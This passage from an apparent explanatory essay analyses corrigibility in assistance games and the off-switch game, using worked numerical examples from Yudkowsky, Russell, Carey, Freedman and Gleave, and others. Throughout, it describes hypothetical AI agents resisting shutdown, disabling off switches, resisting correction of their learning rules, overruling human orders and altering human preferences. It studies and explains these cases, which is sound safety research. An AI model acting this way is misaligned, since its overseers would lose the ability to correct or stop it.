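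R's formula would be wrong if the player wanted to build the porch herself. It rewards a correct block no matter who places it, so once she has laid enough of the porch to show its shape, R has a reason to finish it for her. No value of θ represents her wish to build that part herself, so if she breaks R's blocks, R can only conclude that the plan has no blocks there. As soon as she puts them back, R has a reason to start helping again.

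The paper also outlines how the method might be used to train language models. One model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The judge's verdict would replace the reward formula, so a systematic mistake by the judge would be an error of the kind Carey describes.

An assistant that could observe the true reward would depend less on a formula. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant never sees θ but sees the reward after every round. It gives the first efficient learning methods for such games with a proven guarantee. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also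 shows that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee requires H to follow a prescribed learning method too, which real people may not do. In the garden example, such an assistant would at least receive the −50 after spraying, whereas Carey's R never learns of the penalty. But the guarantee covers only the total over many rounds, so the assistant may have to kill the bees to learn that H cares about them.

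## An agent that no longer learns from the human

The robots that Milli and colleagues simulated obeyed less as they learned more, which helped H as long as they had the right features. This trend is also the basis for an objection to using uncertainty to make machines accept correction. R defers to H because it can learn something about what she wants from her answer. Once R has learned all it expects to learn from her, her objections give it no information, and it has no reason to defer.

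This is called the problem of fully updated deference, after an Arbital article of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who also co-authored the 2015 paper on corrigibility.

### How the incentive to defer runs out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted a robot's incentive to defer to a rational human. The incentive falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty about the value of its action disappears, whatever value it expects the action to have. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the incentive falls below zero.

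Take the earlier illustration in which an action is worth either +4 or −8 to H, and R initially gives the good value a probability of 75%. Suppose the same action comes up every day, H judges it correctly nine times in ten, and R considers only the day ahead. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by nine:

| Approvals so far | R's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Incentive to defer |
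|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 96.4% | 3.57 | 3.44 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 3.95 | 3.58 | −0.37 |
| R is certain | 100% | 4.00 | 3.60 | −0.40 |

R stops asking after one approval. If H approves again without being asked and then objects on the third day, her objection only lowers R's confidence to 96.4%, where it was after the first approval, so R still goes ahead.

R can also lose its reason to defer while it is still very unsure what H wants. In the formula for a Gaussian belief, R gains nothing from deferring if it thinks H would give the same answer whatever the action was worth to her, because it doesn't expect to learn what she wants from that answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still information to gain about it.

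### The option to learn first

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a case where uncertainty seems to work. An AI thinks three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, are equally likely to be the true one. No outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI also believes that people know roughly which is true and that, left to themselves, they would score fairly well on it.

The AI begins to pursue *U*₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ is wrong and that *U*₂ and *U*₃ are now equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI achieves 100 if it pursues the true function and 0 if it pursues a false one, that a compromise between *U*₂ and *U*₃ achieves 50 by either, and that people would achieve 70 without the AI. It then has five options:

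- carry on with *U*₁, worth 0;
- switch to *U*₂, worth 50 on average;
- switch to *U*₃, also worth 50 on average;
- pursue the compromise, worth 50;
- shut down and leave the matter to people, worth 70.

The AI shuts down, although it believes it is much better than people at pursuing any goal it is sure of. Its choice to shut down depends on the compromise being poor. If *U*₂ valued only paperclips and *U*₃ only staples, the AI could fill half the universe with each, which would probably score better on average than anything people would do. A realistic AI would consider many more than three possibilities, so a single compromise would usually be worse and shutdown would look better.

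But the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid being shut down, keep studying people until it knows which function is true, and then pursue that one. If the delay reduces the value of this option by 10, to 90, the AI no longer shuts down.

An AI that can foresee that it will eventually know enough has a reason to resist being switched off even before it finishes learning. Until then, people are still useful to it as a source of information, so it may keep asking them questions and taking their answers seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that tries to explain the argument, imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its programmers argue that it should let them shut it down because it doesn't know which colour that is, so the AI asks them and they tell it.

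A designer might try to rule out the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can't learn any more. Yudkowsky argues that this also removes the AI's reason to defer. The AI shut down because it expected people to act differently depending on which function was true, but if they do, it can learn the true function by watching them. If it believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the true function, it has no reason to expect their actions to serve that function. It then averages over the possibilities it cannot tell apart and acts as though the average were a fixed goal.

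### Becoming certain of the right thing or the wrong one

If the AI's list includes what people really value, the sixth option leaves them better off, with 90 instead of 70, because the AI refused to shut down. If the list doesn't include it, the 90 is only the AI's estimate and the true result could be terrible, even though the AI makes the same calculation.

An R that has correctly learned H's values may do her no harm by overruling a mistaken order, as when she absent-mindedly asks for tea and it makes coffee. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that knowing someone's utility function isn't enough. R might know exactly how much H likes coffee but not know, as she does, that the milk has gone off. So even an R that is certain of her values should listen to her about facts.

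If her values lie outside R's prior, R can become certain of something false. A contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she begs for chocolate, the AI may decide that she has a bias against admitting to such plain tastes. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how this could happen. R considers only two possibilities, that H likes vanilla (60%) and that she likes strawberry (40%), and it expects her to ask for the wrong flavour now and then:

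| What R thinks H likes | Asks for vanilla | Asks for strawberry | Asks for chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Strawberry | 5% | 90% | 5% |

In fact H likes chocolate, and she asks for it. R multiplies 0.6 by 0.05 to get 0.03 for vanilla, and 0.4 by 0.05 to get 0.02 for strawberry, so its probabilities are still 60% and 40%. They stay the same even after ten requests in a row, though the chance of such a run under R's model was about one in ten trillion.

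R is still unsure at this point, with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of vanilla. Now suppose that H makes 30 requests, and that three times the shop is out of chocolate and she asks for vanilla. Each request for vanilla multiplies the odds by 18, so they rise to about 8,700 to 1. R is now more than 99.9% sure that H likes vanilla, although she asked for chocolate the other 27 times.

Even requests for chocolate can make R more confident if R expects strawberry lovers and vanilla lovers to make them at slightly different rates. If R thought that strawberry lovers ask for chocolate 6% of the time and vanilla lovers 5% of the time, then 50 requests for chocolate would make it more than 99.9% sure that H likes strawberry.

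Carey points out that if R has a wrong prior or reward formula, its posterior won't converge to the true value. The ice cream example shows that the posterior may still converge to a wrong value. An engineer who measured only R's confidence would think R had learned H's tastes very well, but R would interpret an order to stop serving vanilla as another mistake by H.

### Correcting what R believes and correcting how it learns

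H can correct some of R's mistakes. If she likes strawberry and R believes she likes vanilla, a few requests will correct that belief, and R has no incentive to resist, because a more accurate belief earns it more reward. But suppose an engineer sees the 27 requests and wants to add chocolate to the list of flavours R considers.

R judges this change by its current beliefs. Even if the engineer gives chocolate a starting probability of one in a thousand, the edited robot will serve chocolate every day after seeing the same 30 requests. The present R is almost certain that H would dislike this. If the right flavour is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, R expects nearly 1 a day if it stays as it is and almost nothing if it accepts the edit. R therefore has a reason to resist the engineer, which grows stronger as evidence of its mistake accumulates.

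R would have resisted the engineer much less before the first request. At that point, R would expect the edited robot to serve the right flavour nearly as often as before, since H would have to slip several times to mislead it. But R would still expect a small loss, and Carey's games show that a small loss can make an agent avoid correction if nothing outweighs it.

A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* says CIRL provides "object-level corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the agent's beliefs about its objective, which they couldn't do if the objective were fixed. The commenter thinks we would ideally want corrigibility at every level, including the rules by which the agent forms those beliefs. Yudkowsky likewise argues in the Arbital article that if a new learning rule would lead an AI to different conclusions, the AI has the same reason to protect its current rule as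 an ordinary AI has to protect a fixed utility function.

To accept a change to its learning rule, R would have to believe that its own reasoning about H's values will go wrong, even after taking into account the warning that it will. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't believe this. When R sees people reach for the button, it updates on that evidence and then trusts the updated belief.

Yudkowsky compares the belief R would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. R would likewise have to believe that whatever it concludes about its goal will be wrong, with shutting down as the only exception. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but Yudkowsky leaves open whether any of them could be used to make an agent accept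 correction.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell

Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on assistance games. Astral Codex Ten published Russell's objections to the argument, along with Yudkowsky's replies.

Russell's main objection was that the argument gives the AI an absurd prior. An AI could become certain that people want a universe full of paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He thought a sensible design would start from a weak prior and narrow it gradually. While the AI was still unsure, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

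Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, this average will be so far from true human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

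Russell also applied the off-switch game to the sixth option, in which the AI proposes to do nothing and keep observing. The AI should announce this plan and let H veto it, like any other plan, unless it already knows what she will decide. He asked what the problem would be if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

Russell and Yudkowsky assume different things about people. Russell's answer follows from the theorem about a rational H, who stops the AI only when stopping it is better by the utility function that the AI is trying to maximise. If keeping the AI running is worth 90 and shutting it down is worth 70, this H will let it run, so the AI loses nothing by asking her. In Yudkowsky's example, people pursue something that is only close to what the AI is trying to maximise. The AI may then expect them to shut it down when carrying on would be better by its utility function. This happens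 if the AI is wrong about their values, or if it is right about them but people make mistakes.

They also disagreed about how much a small error matters. Russell considered a prior that leaves out the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that an AI maximising it would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. He thought this would probably be far better than people could manage alone. He is right on that definition, but it already assumes that the error has a small effect. Astral Codex Ten claims that the AI would resist shutdown even with an error of 0.1%, which is compatible with his view. Neither side shows whether a designer who writes a nearly correct prior will get a nearly correct result. Skalse and Abate's work on inferred rewards suggests that she can't take this for granted.

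Russell also objected that learning values is much easier than writing them all down. Similarly, someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in her head can still write a correct program that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he said that a perfect rule would give us an AI we never needed to stop, which is different from an AI that would let us stop it if we had made a mistake in the rule.

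Yudkowsky and Russell also disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build such an agent. Yudkowsky had written that we don't know how to give modern AI systems goals of this kind, and Russell answered that this was true, at most, of systems based on deep learning. The Minecraft assistant has since weakened even this narrower claim, because it used a neural network to learn to play an assistance game. But Yudkowsky had made an exception for artificial environments that the programmers fully understand, and the assistant's grid of blocks is one of these.

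Astral Codex Ten did not take a side and suggested that the disagreement is ultimately about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. I. J. Good's theorem about free information doesn't settle this, because it concerns only what R expects under its own model.

### Is certainty the real fault?

The commenter who wrote about object-level corrigibility blames misspecification more than certainty. In the commenter's view, CIRL still mostly works if H is irrational, as long as R knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior covers her true values. A fully updated R then goes wrong only if its model of her behaviour or its prior over her values is misspecified. The ice cream robot supports this view, because its list was wrong from the start and learning only made it act on the error with more confidence.

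This seems to be the correct diagnosis, and Yudkowsky's article is compatible with it. He accepts that if we could write a prior that reliably led an AI to our true values, we could build that AI and let it improve itself. He wants AI systems to accept correction because he thinks nobody knows how to write such a prior. If misspecification is the fault, R's uncertainty protects people only against mistakes that R's model allows for. Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on incomplete preferences, also claim only that uncertainty is necessary for an AI to defer.

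How long R takes to become certain still matters. While the ice cream robot is undecided between vanilla and strawberry, it has a reason to show H the tub before serving, and she can send it back. It loses that reason once it is sure. A designer who expects errors in the prior therefore has more chances to find them if R learns slowly.

### Uncertainty about the human as well

If the problem is that R has a wrong model of H, R could remain uncertain about that model too. Another commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* says researchers could either make such models more accurate, through cognitive science or learning, or build systems that still work when the model is wrong, perhaps by using several models of people at once. The commenter prefers the second approach because removing every error seems impossible without simulating a human mind.

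In the ice cream example, a wider range of possibilities works very well. If R starts with a one in a thousand probability that the human prefers chocolate, and expects a chocolate lover to ask for it 90% of the time, three requests raise that probability to about 85%.

But R can now explain the same requests in more than one way. Suppose it considers two possibilities: the human is a chocolate lover who asks for what she likes, or a vanilla lover who is embarrassed and asks for chocolate. Both would ask for chocolate 90% of the time, and both would send back a bowl of vanilla. If R starts out 80% sure that the human is the embarrassed vanilla lover, it will remain 80% sure however often she asks for chocolate, and it will keep serving vanilla.

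R will always be uncertain about H's values in this case, but this doesn't make it defer, because both explanations predict the same objection. Only the prior could help, and the designer would have to know that this kind of embarrassment is rare. Observing H in other situations might separate the two explanations, for example if she eats vanilla when she thinks she is alone. But to learn from that, R first has to assume something about how she behaves when alone.

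R will also update its beliefs about which model of H is right. If none of its models is accurate, it may become confident in the one that fits best, as it did with the flavours. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* mentions some standard remedies in its discussion, including statistical models whose complexity can grow with the data and "safe Bayes", a family of methods that give each observation less weight when the model may be wrong. Giving observations less weight would slow the ice cream robot's convergence on vanilla, but it would not add chocolate to the robot's list of flavours.

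In their paper on signalling, Benavoli and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether designers could use what they know about human utility to build priors that favour deferring. They also doubt that a human and a robot would share knowledge of the prior in practice, as their model assumes. A prior that favours deferring would help most at the start. After enough observations, the robot would defer only if those observations still gave it a reason to.

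### Learning from someone or something else

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may also have a reason to disable its off switch if it can learn about the objective from something other than the human's decision.

In the one-round game, this happens only if H can make mistakes, since no other source can improve on a rational H's answer. For the earlier action worth +4 or −8, before R has seen any approvals, deferring to an H who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 2.5. If R could instead judge the action from H's old emails and be wrong only 5% of the time, following the emails would be worth 2.75, so R would gain 0.25 by disabling the switch and using them.

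R might prefer to read the emails and listen to H. It would still have a reason to disable the switch, because it would want to treat her answer as advice that it can overrule.

If R's model is correct, H also gains from this. But R uses the same model to read the emails and to estimate that they mislead it only 5% of the time. The ice cream robot could search H's emails for years and treat every mention of chocolate as a mistake. In the original game, once R defers, H can stop a bad action even if R has completely misunderstood why she objects. She loses that protection if R disables the switch and relies on the emails, and R's calculation does not account for the loss.

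## Repeated rounds, costly questions, private information and several agents

H's old emails gave R a reason to disable the switch because they offered another way to learn what she wants. A second round has a similar effect because it lets R ask H another question. R's reward formula can be entirely correct in such a game, so R may benefit H by ignoring an order.

### A hundred rounds

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, R can act, propose an action to H, do nothing, or shut itself off, which ends the game. H can approve a proposal or order R to shut down, and R then decides how to respond. As in Carey's second game, H can't enforce the order. Both players want the highest total reward over all rounds, and later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

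The example lasts 100 rounds, and R has two actions, *a* and *b*. Each use of *a* is worth −1 to H and each use of *b* is worth 1, but R doesn't know this. R proposes *a* in the first round, and H tells it to shut down.

If this were the only round, R would obey, because the order shows that *a* is worth no more than 0. With 99 rounds left, R disobeys. It does nothing for the rest of the first round and proposes *b* in the second. H approves, and R carries out *b* from then on, for a total of 99, compared with 0 if it had obeyed.

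Asking has no downside, so R will stay on if it sees any chance that *b* is good. If R puts that chance at 1%, staying on is worth 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, and shutting down is worth 0. If H rejects *b* as well, R will stay on for as long as it has other actions to suggest. Yudkowsky described this option, in which the AI avoids shutdown so that it can keep learning.

R's refusal leaves H 99 better off. Her order was a poor guide to her wishes because "shut down" was her only way to reject *a*. If R always obeyed, she would do better to approve *a* once, lose 1, and hope that R proposed *b* in the next round.

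### A third reply

Freedman and Gleave restore deference by giving H a third reply, "wait", which instructs R to drop the proposed action but stay on. A rational H says "wait" if some other action would be worth having, and orders a shutdown only if none would. R can therefore infer from a shutdown order that neither *a* nor *b* is worth more than 0, and it shuts down because it has nothing to gain by staying on. In the original example, H says "wait", R proposes *b*, and H gets the same 99 without R disobeying her.

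This requires more of H than the one-round game did, because she has to judge every action R might propose later, including those it hasn't mentioned.

Even a small chance that H replies wrongly can undo the repair and lead R to refuse shutdown. Suppose R thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and expects H to give the wrong reply 1% of the time. After she orders a shutdown, R still sees a 1% chance that *b* is good and she meant to say "wait". It can ask about *b* in each of the next two rounds and carry it out only if she approves both times. R expects this to be worth about 0.0097, compared with 0 for shutting down, so it stays on. The refusal benefits H on average, even though there is a 99% chance that she meant the order.

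### Plans that are too long to judge

R can also propose a plan that covers many rounds and specifies what it will do after each possible reply. Such plans grow quickly with the number of rounds. If H answers yes or no in each of ten rounds, a complete plan must cover 1,024 sequences of answers. Freedman and Gleave expect H to make more mistakes as plans get longer, and those mistakes make R more willing to overrule her.

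Suppose R is 90% sure that its plan is good, and that a good plan would help H as much as a bad one would harm her. If she orders R to stop, R obeys as long as it expects her to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Now suppose she has a 2% chance of misjudging each step, and misjudging any step makes her misjudge the whole plan. Her error rate is just under 10% for a five-step plan, so R obeys, but over 11% for a six-step plan, so R carries it out despite her order.

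This serves H on average if R is right about both the plan and her error rate. If R overestimates how often she errs, it will ignore orders it should have followed.

A designer could make R obey by having it believe that H never errs. But H might approve a plan without noticing a harmful side effect, and R would conclude that she wanted that effect. Freedman and Gleave suggest that H should instead approve only plans in which R asks her about one small action at a time. She can check that a plan does this without working through all its branches, and can then judge each action accurately.

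It is unclear how small an action has to be. A comment under the post points out that the original CIRL paper treats making paperclips as a single action. One could also describe the same work as building and running a factory, or as bending one piece of wire after another. The commenter considers how to choose the scale an unsolved problem for reward learning in general.

### When questions cost something

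Asking about every small action takes up H's time. Suppose R is tidying a kitchen, and moving a mug is worth 1 to H 99% of the time and −5 otherwise. If R moves the mug without asking, the expected value is 0.94. A rational H would stop R in the bad cases, so asking first is worth 0.99 minus the value of the time H spends answering. R therefore asks only if that time is worth less than 0.05 to H.

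If each question lowers H's payoff by 0.2, an R that asks before each of 100 such actions earns her 79 on average, and one that never asks earns her 94, so H is better off if R doesn't ask. If a mistake lowered her payoff by 500 instead of 5, R would ask, because moving the mug unasked would then be worth about −4.

Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a sofa cushion, whether it should shut off. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. They leave open whether a robot that skips some of these questions still counts as accepting correction. Such a robot acts without first giving its owner a chance to stop it, but it still values her feedback and shuts down if she tells it to.

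### Are these failures mild?

Freedman and Gleave argue that such failures may do little harm. In their analysis, an R that does not fully defer typically pauses for more information or acts cautiously, and is unlikely to carry out the proposal that H rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how close to full deference an agent needs to be.

This describes the 100-round game well but fits the other two cases less well. An R that overrules H's verdict on a long plan carries out the plan she rejected. An R that skips a question to spare her from answering acts before she can object. Even a pause is harmless only if R makes good decisions afterwards, because R is still on and can act later.

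In the discussion under the post, one contributor defends only the narrower claim that some of the disobedient behaviour in these games is mild, and accepts that this doesn't show that the best policy in a CIRL game is usually of this kind. Another commenter expects the best policies in assistance games to avoid shutdown, as they do when an agent first learns a reward function and then maximises it.

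Neth considers a similar defence, that R might defer in almost every case. He replies that nobody has given a good reason to expect refusals to be so rare, and he thinks it is up to CIRL's supporters to provide one.

### When R knows something that H doesn't

In the original game, H knows everything relevant that R knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption, but H is still rational, asking H still doesn't reduce the payoff, and the game still lasts one round. H and R each observe part of a randomly drawn state of the world. R can then act, wait for H's decision or switch itself off. Both receive the same payoff, and the paper studies the pair of policies that maximizes its average.

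In their main example, H wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and R has code that works properly on only one of them. H knows the version and R knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff from running the code is:

| H's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

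Not running the code is worth 0. Running modern code on the older system crashes it, while running legacy code on the newer system only leaves the files undeleted.

Suppose R always waits. H doesn't know which code R has, so she has to decide using the average payoff of letting R go ahead on her version. That average is −1 on version 1.0, so she switches R off, and 2 on version 2.0, so she lets R go ahead. The expected payoff is 1.

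Now suppose R runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. If R waits, H knows that the code is modern, so she stops it if she has version 1.0 and allows it if she has version 2.0. Waiting with modern code is therefore worth 2.5 on average across the two versions. The expected payoff is now 1.75, and an earlier version of the paper identifies these policies as the only optimal pair.

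R therefore bypasses a perfectly rational H whenever it has legacy code. This serves H, as measured by the payoff both players are maximising. She loses 1 when the legacy code runs on version 2.0, but because R stays silent whenever it has legacy code, she can interpret its questions correctly in the other cases.

The researchers warn that this payoff may not capture everything H cares about. Many human preferences are too complex for the usual reward functions to express, so a policy that earns the highest payoff could still be bad for her. A designer might then accept a lower payoff to get an R that leaves more decisions to H.

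The paper also proves two general results. If R knows nothing useful that H doesn't know, as in the original game, there is an optimal pair of policies in which R always defers. If H knows nothing useful that R doesn't know, there is an optimal pair in which R never defers. The second result is more worrying for powerful AI systems, because they may have more sensors than their operators and process information faster.

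### More information can mean less deference

These results suggest that a designer could make R defer more by giving H more information. In the optimal policies, better information for either player never lowers the expected payoff. But it can make R defer less, as a variant of the file example shows. The system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

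| H's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If H can see only the first digit of the version number, R does best by always waiting. H stops the code on both version 1 systems, where it is worth −0.75 on average, and allows it on version 2.0. The expected payoff is 1.

If H can see the full version number, R does best to run type A at once and ask only about type B. H then knows that a question means type B, so she stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two. The pair run the code in every case except the one worth −5, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if R asked every time. So H again does better, by the model's payoff, when R runs type A without waiting for her.

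Giving R less information can also make it defer less. New information lets the players distinguish cases they previously had to treat alike, and the best way to use it may require R to wait more often or less often.

In another variant of the game, the players can exchange messages before R chooses. In the first file example, R could tell H which type of code it has and always leave the decision to her. She would then run the code only when it matched her system, for an expected payoff of 2. H could instead tell R which version she has. R would then make the same choices without asking for her approval, and the expected payoff would again be 2. A designer who looked only at the payoff would have no reason to prefer the first arrangement, which keeps the off switch in use.

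When a player can't send everything it knows, it is harder to predict how the set of available messages affects deference. The paper proves that in some games R defers less when it has a larger set of messages, and that in others R defers less when H has a smaller set. Adding messages never lowers the best achievable payoff.

All this assumes that H can work out why R is asking. The paper also considers an H who ignores R's reason for asking and goes only by what she has seen herself. Better information can then lower the expected payoff, so R may have a reason to give her a less informative view. This would serve H as measured by the shared payoff, but it would also leave her less able to notice if R was wrong.

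These are proofs that such games exist. The researchers leave open how often similar situations arise in practice.

### Agents that would each wait alone

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether agents that would each defer alone will also defer together. In their two-agent version, the agents simultaneously choose whether to act, wait for H or switch themselves off. H knows the true payoffs but is noisily rational. If both agents wait, she can allow both actions, either one or neither. The true payoff is the same for everyone, but the agents may have different beliefs about it.

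The analysis looks for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither agent expects to do better by changing only its own choice. A group accepts correction if "both wait" is an equilibrium and no agent in any equilibrium prefers another action to waiting.

Agrawal and colleagues first derive a simple rule for a single agent. If R's belief about its action is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and H is noisily rational with error parameter β, R defers exactly when

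|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, R defers as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

The main positive theorem applies when payoffs are additive, meaning that running both actions is worth the sum of running each alone. If each agent would wait when the other is off, both waiting is an equilibrium. If each strictly prefers to wait in that situation, it is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random. This is because the other agent's action contributes the same amount whatever this agent does, so that amount cancels when the agent compares its options, and it faces the same choice it would face alone. The result holds for any number of agents.

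The theorem can fail when the joint payoff is not the sum of the individual payoffs. In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%, so the joint payoff is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what each campaign would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1.

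The first number in each cell is what agent 1 expects, and the second is what agent 2 expects:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching its campaign is worth 0.48. But if both plan to wait, Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching at once. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. With both launching, neither wants to change its choice, and this is the only equilibrium without randomisation.

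If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. By launching its own campaign, the agent prevents this and takes part of the budget away from the other one.

The single-agent rule explains the result if we apply it to what an agent adds when the other is already acting. Agent 1 adds 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Under the rule, it would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16, so it doesn't wait. Sharing the budget makes the agent surer that its own campaign will help, because that campaign also displaces one the agent thinks is bad.

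Here the refusal harms H by both agents' estimates. Agent 1 expects −0.10 when both launch and 0.39 when both wait, and agent 2 expects 0.10 and 0.40. Each prefers that both wait, but neither can bring that about alone. If each campaign had its own budget and the profits added up, both agents would wait.

The agents in this example disagree even though they know each other's beliefs, but the failure can also occur when agents agree. Suppose both agents expect each campaign to be worth 0.4, and running both brings a bonus of 0.15. Each agent would wait if it were acting alone. But if the other launches, launching adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so launching together is an equilibrium. By a rough calculation, both agents expect this to be slightly better for H than both waiting, so their refusal serves her if their shared belief is right.

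The failure occurs only if H makes mistakes. A perfectly rational H would always choose the best option available to her, and an agent that waits gives her more options without removing any. Waiting would therefore never be worse than acting or switching off, whatever the other agent did.

Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure with several other ways of combining payoffs, and describe it as the norm. But their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Letting one agent move first, or letting the agents agree to wait, might prevent some of these failures or create new ones.

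### What R must assume about its own reasoning

The cases so far assume that R reasons as the theory requires. Neth's doubts about this assumption concern Good's theorem on free information, to which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result.

If learning costs nothing, an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule satisfies this inequality:

Σ *p*(*e*) × (best expected utility after learning *e*) ≥ best expected utility now

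The sum runs over everything R might learn, and *p*(*e*) is the probability of learning *e*. The inequality can fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility.

In an invented example, R has an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 to H. If R asks H, her answer is right 90% of the time. R values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Acting at once is then worth −30 + 0.5² × 40 = −20, and switching itself off is worth 0, so without asking, R would switch itself off.

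If R asks and follows her answer, it has a 45% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 5% chance of −30. It values this at

−30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.45² × 10 = −0.9

R therefore switches itself off without asking. Letting R decide for itself after hearing from H wouldn't help, because H's approval would raise the value R places on acting to 2.4. R would then act, and it can foresee that the approval might be wrong. An agent that maximised expected utility would value asking at 3.

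This R doesn't resist shutdown, but it gives up something that would have been worth 3 to H on average. Whether that harms her depends on her attitude to risk. If she weighs bad outcomes as R does, the refusal is in her interest. Neth notes that many people are sensitive to risk and might want AI agents to be so too, so ruling out such agents would have a drawback.

R may also doubt that it will update correctly. Even with enough computing power, an advanced agent would know that it is a physical system whose updating could malfunction. Neth argues that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

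If R might misread a rational H's answer, this affects its choice in the same way as if she might give the wrong answer. The surer R is that its action is good, the smaller the chance of misreading needed to make it stop listening to her. Not listening serves H if R has judged its own reliability correctly. It would be better still for R to let her answer take effect directly, because R could not then misread it.

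Learning has a downside if the question changes what H wants. Neth worries that R might have an incentive to change H's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Such an R could let H switch it off whenever she asked, because she would no longer want to. H might then be much worse off by her old preferences, even though she would have lost nothing by her new ones.

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI agent will defer. Strong assumptions about how the agent reasons make interesting proofs possible, but real agents may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more agents, but little can be proved from them. He allows that some set of assumptions might be weak enough to cover nearly all plausible agents and still strong enough to guarantee deference, but he doubts we know enough about future AI agents to find it. He does not object to the broader idea of teaching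 an agent gradually what people want instead of giving it a fixed reward function.

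## Designs that do not depend on a correct value model

Instead of looking for assumptions that guarantee deference, a designer could make the shutdown button depend on as little of R's model as possible. Carey ends his paper by asking for a design of this kind. It would have a shutdown module so small and simple that engineers could rigorously verify its code, and the module would stop the system even if the programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere. He sets three requirements:

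1. The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three should hold even if the reward formula, the prior or the set of actions is wrong.

The hard-coded stop in Carey's later games meets the first requirement. Game 4 fails the second, because a faulty R used the rain barrel to avoid an expected loss of 0.07 from an accidental shutdown. Game 6 meets the third only because using the barrel happens to carry a loss of 0.01 for R, whereas Carey wants the designer to provide such an incentive on purpose. In Game 4, a bonus of 0.08 for staying within range of the stop signal would have been enough. But a designer can't know in advance how much R will expect to gain by avoiding the button if its formula is faulty.

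Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system in the CIRL framework, but he didn't provide one.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

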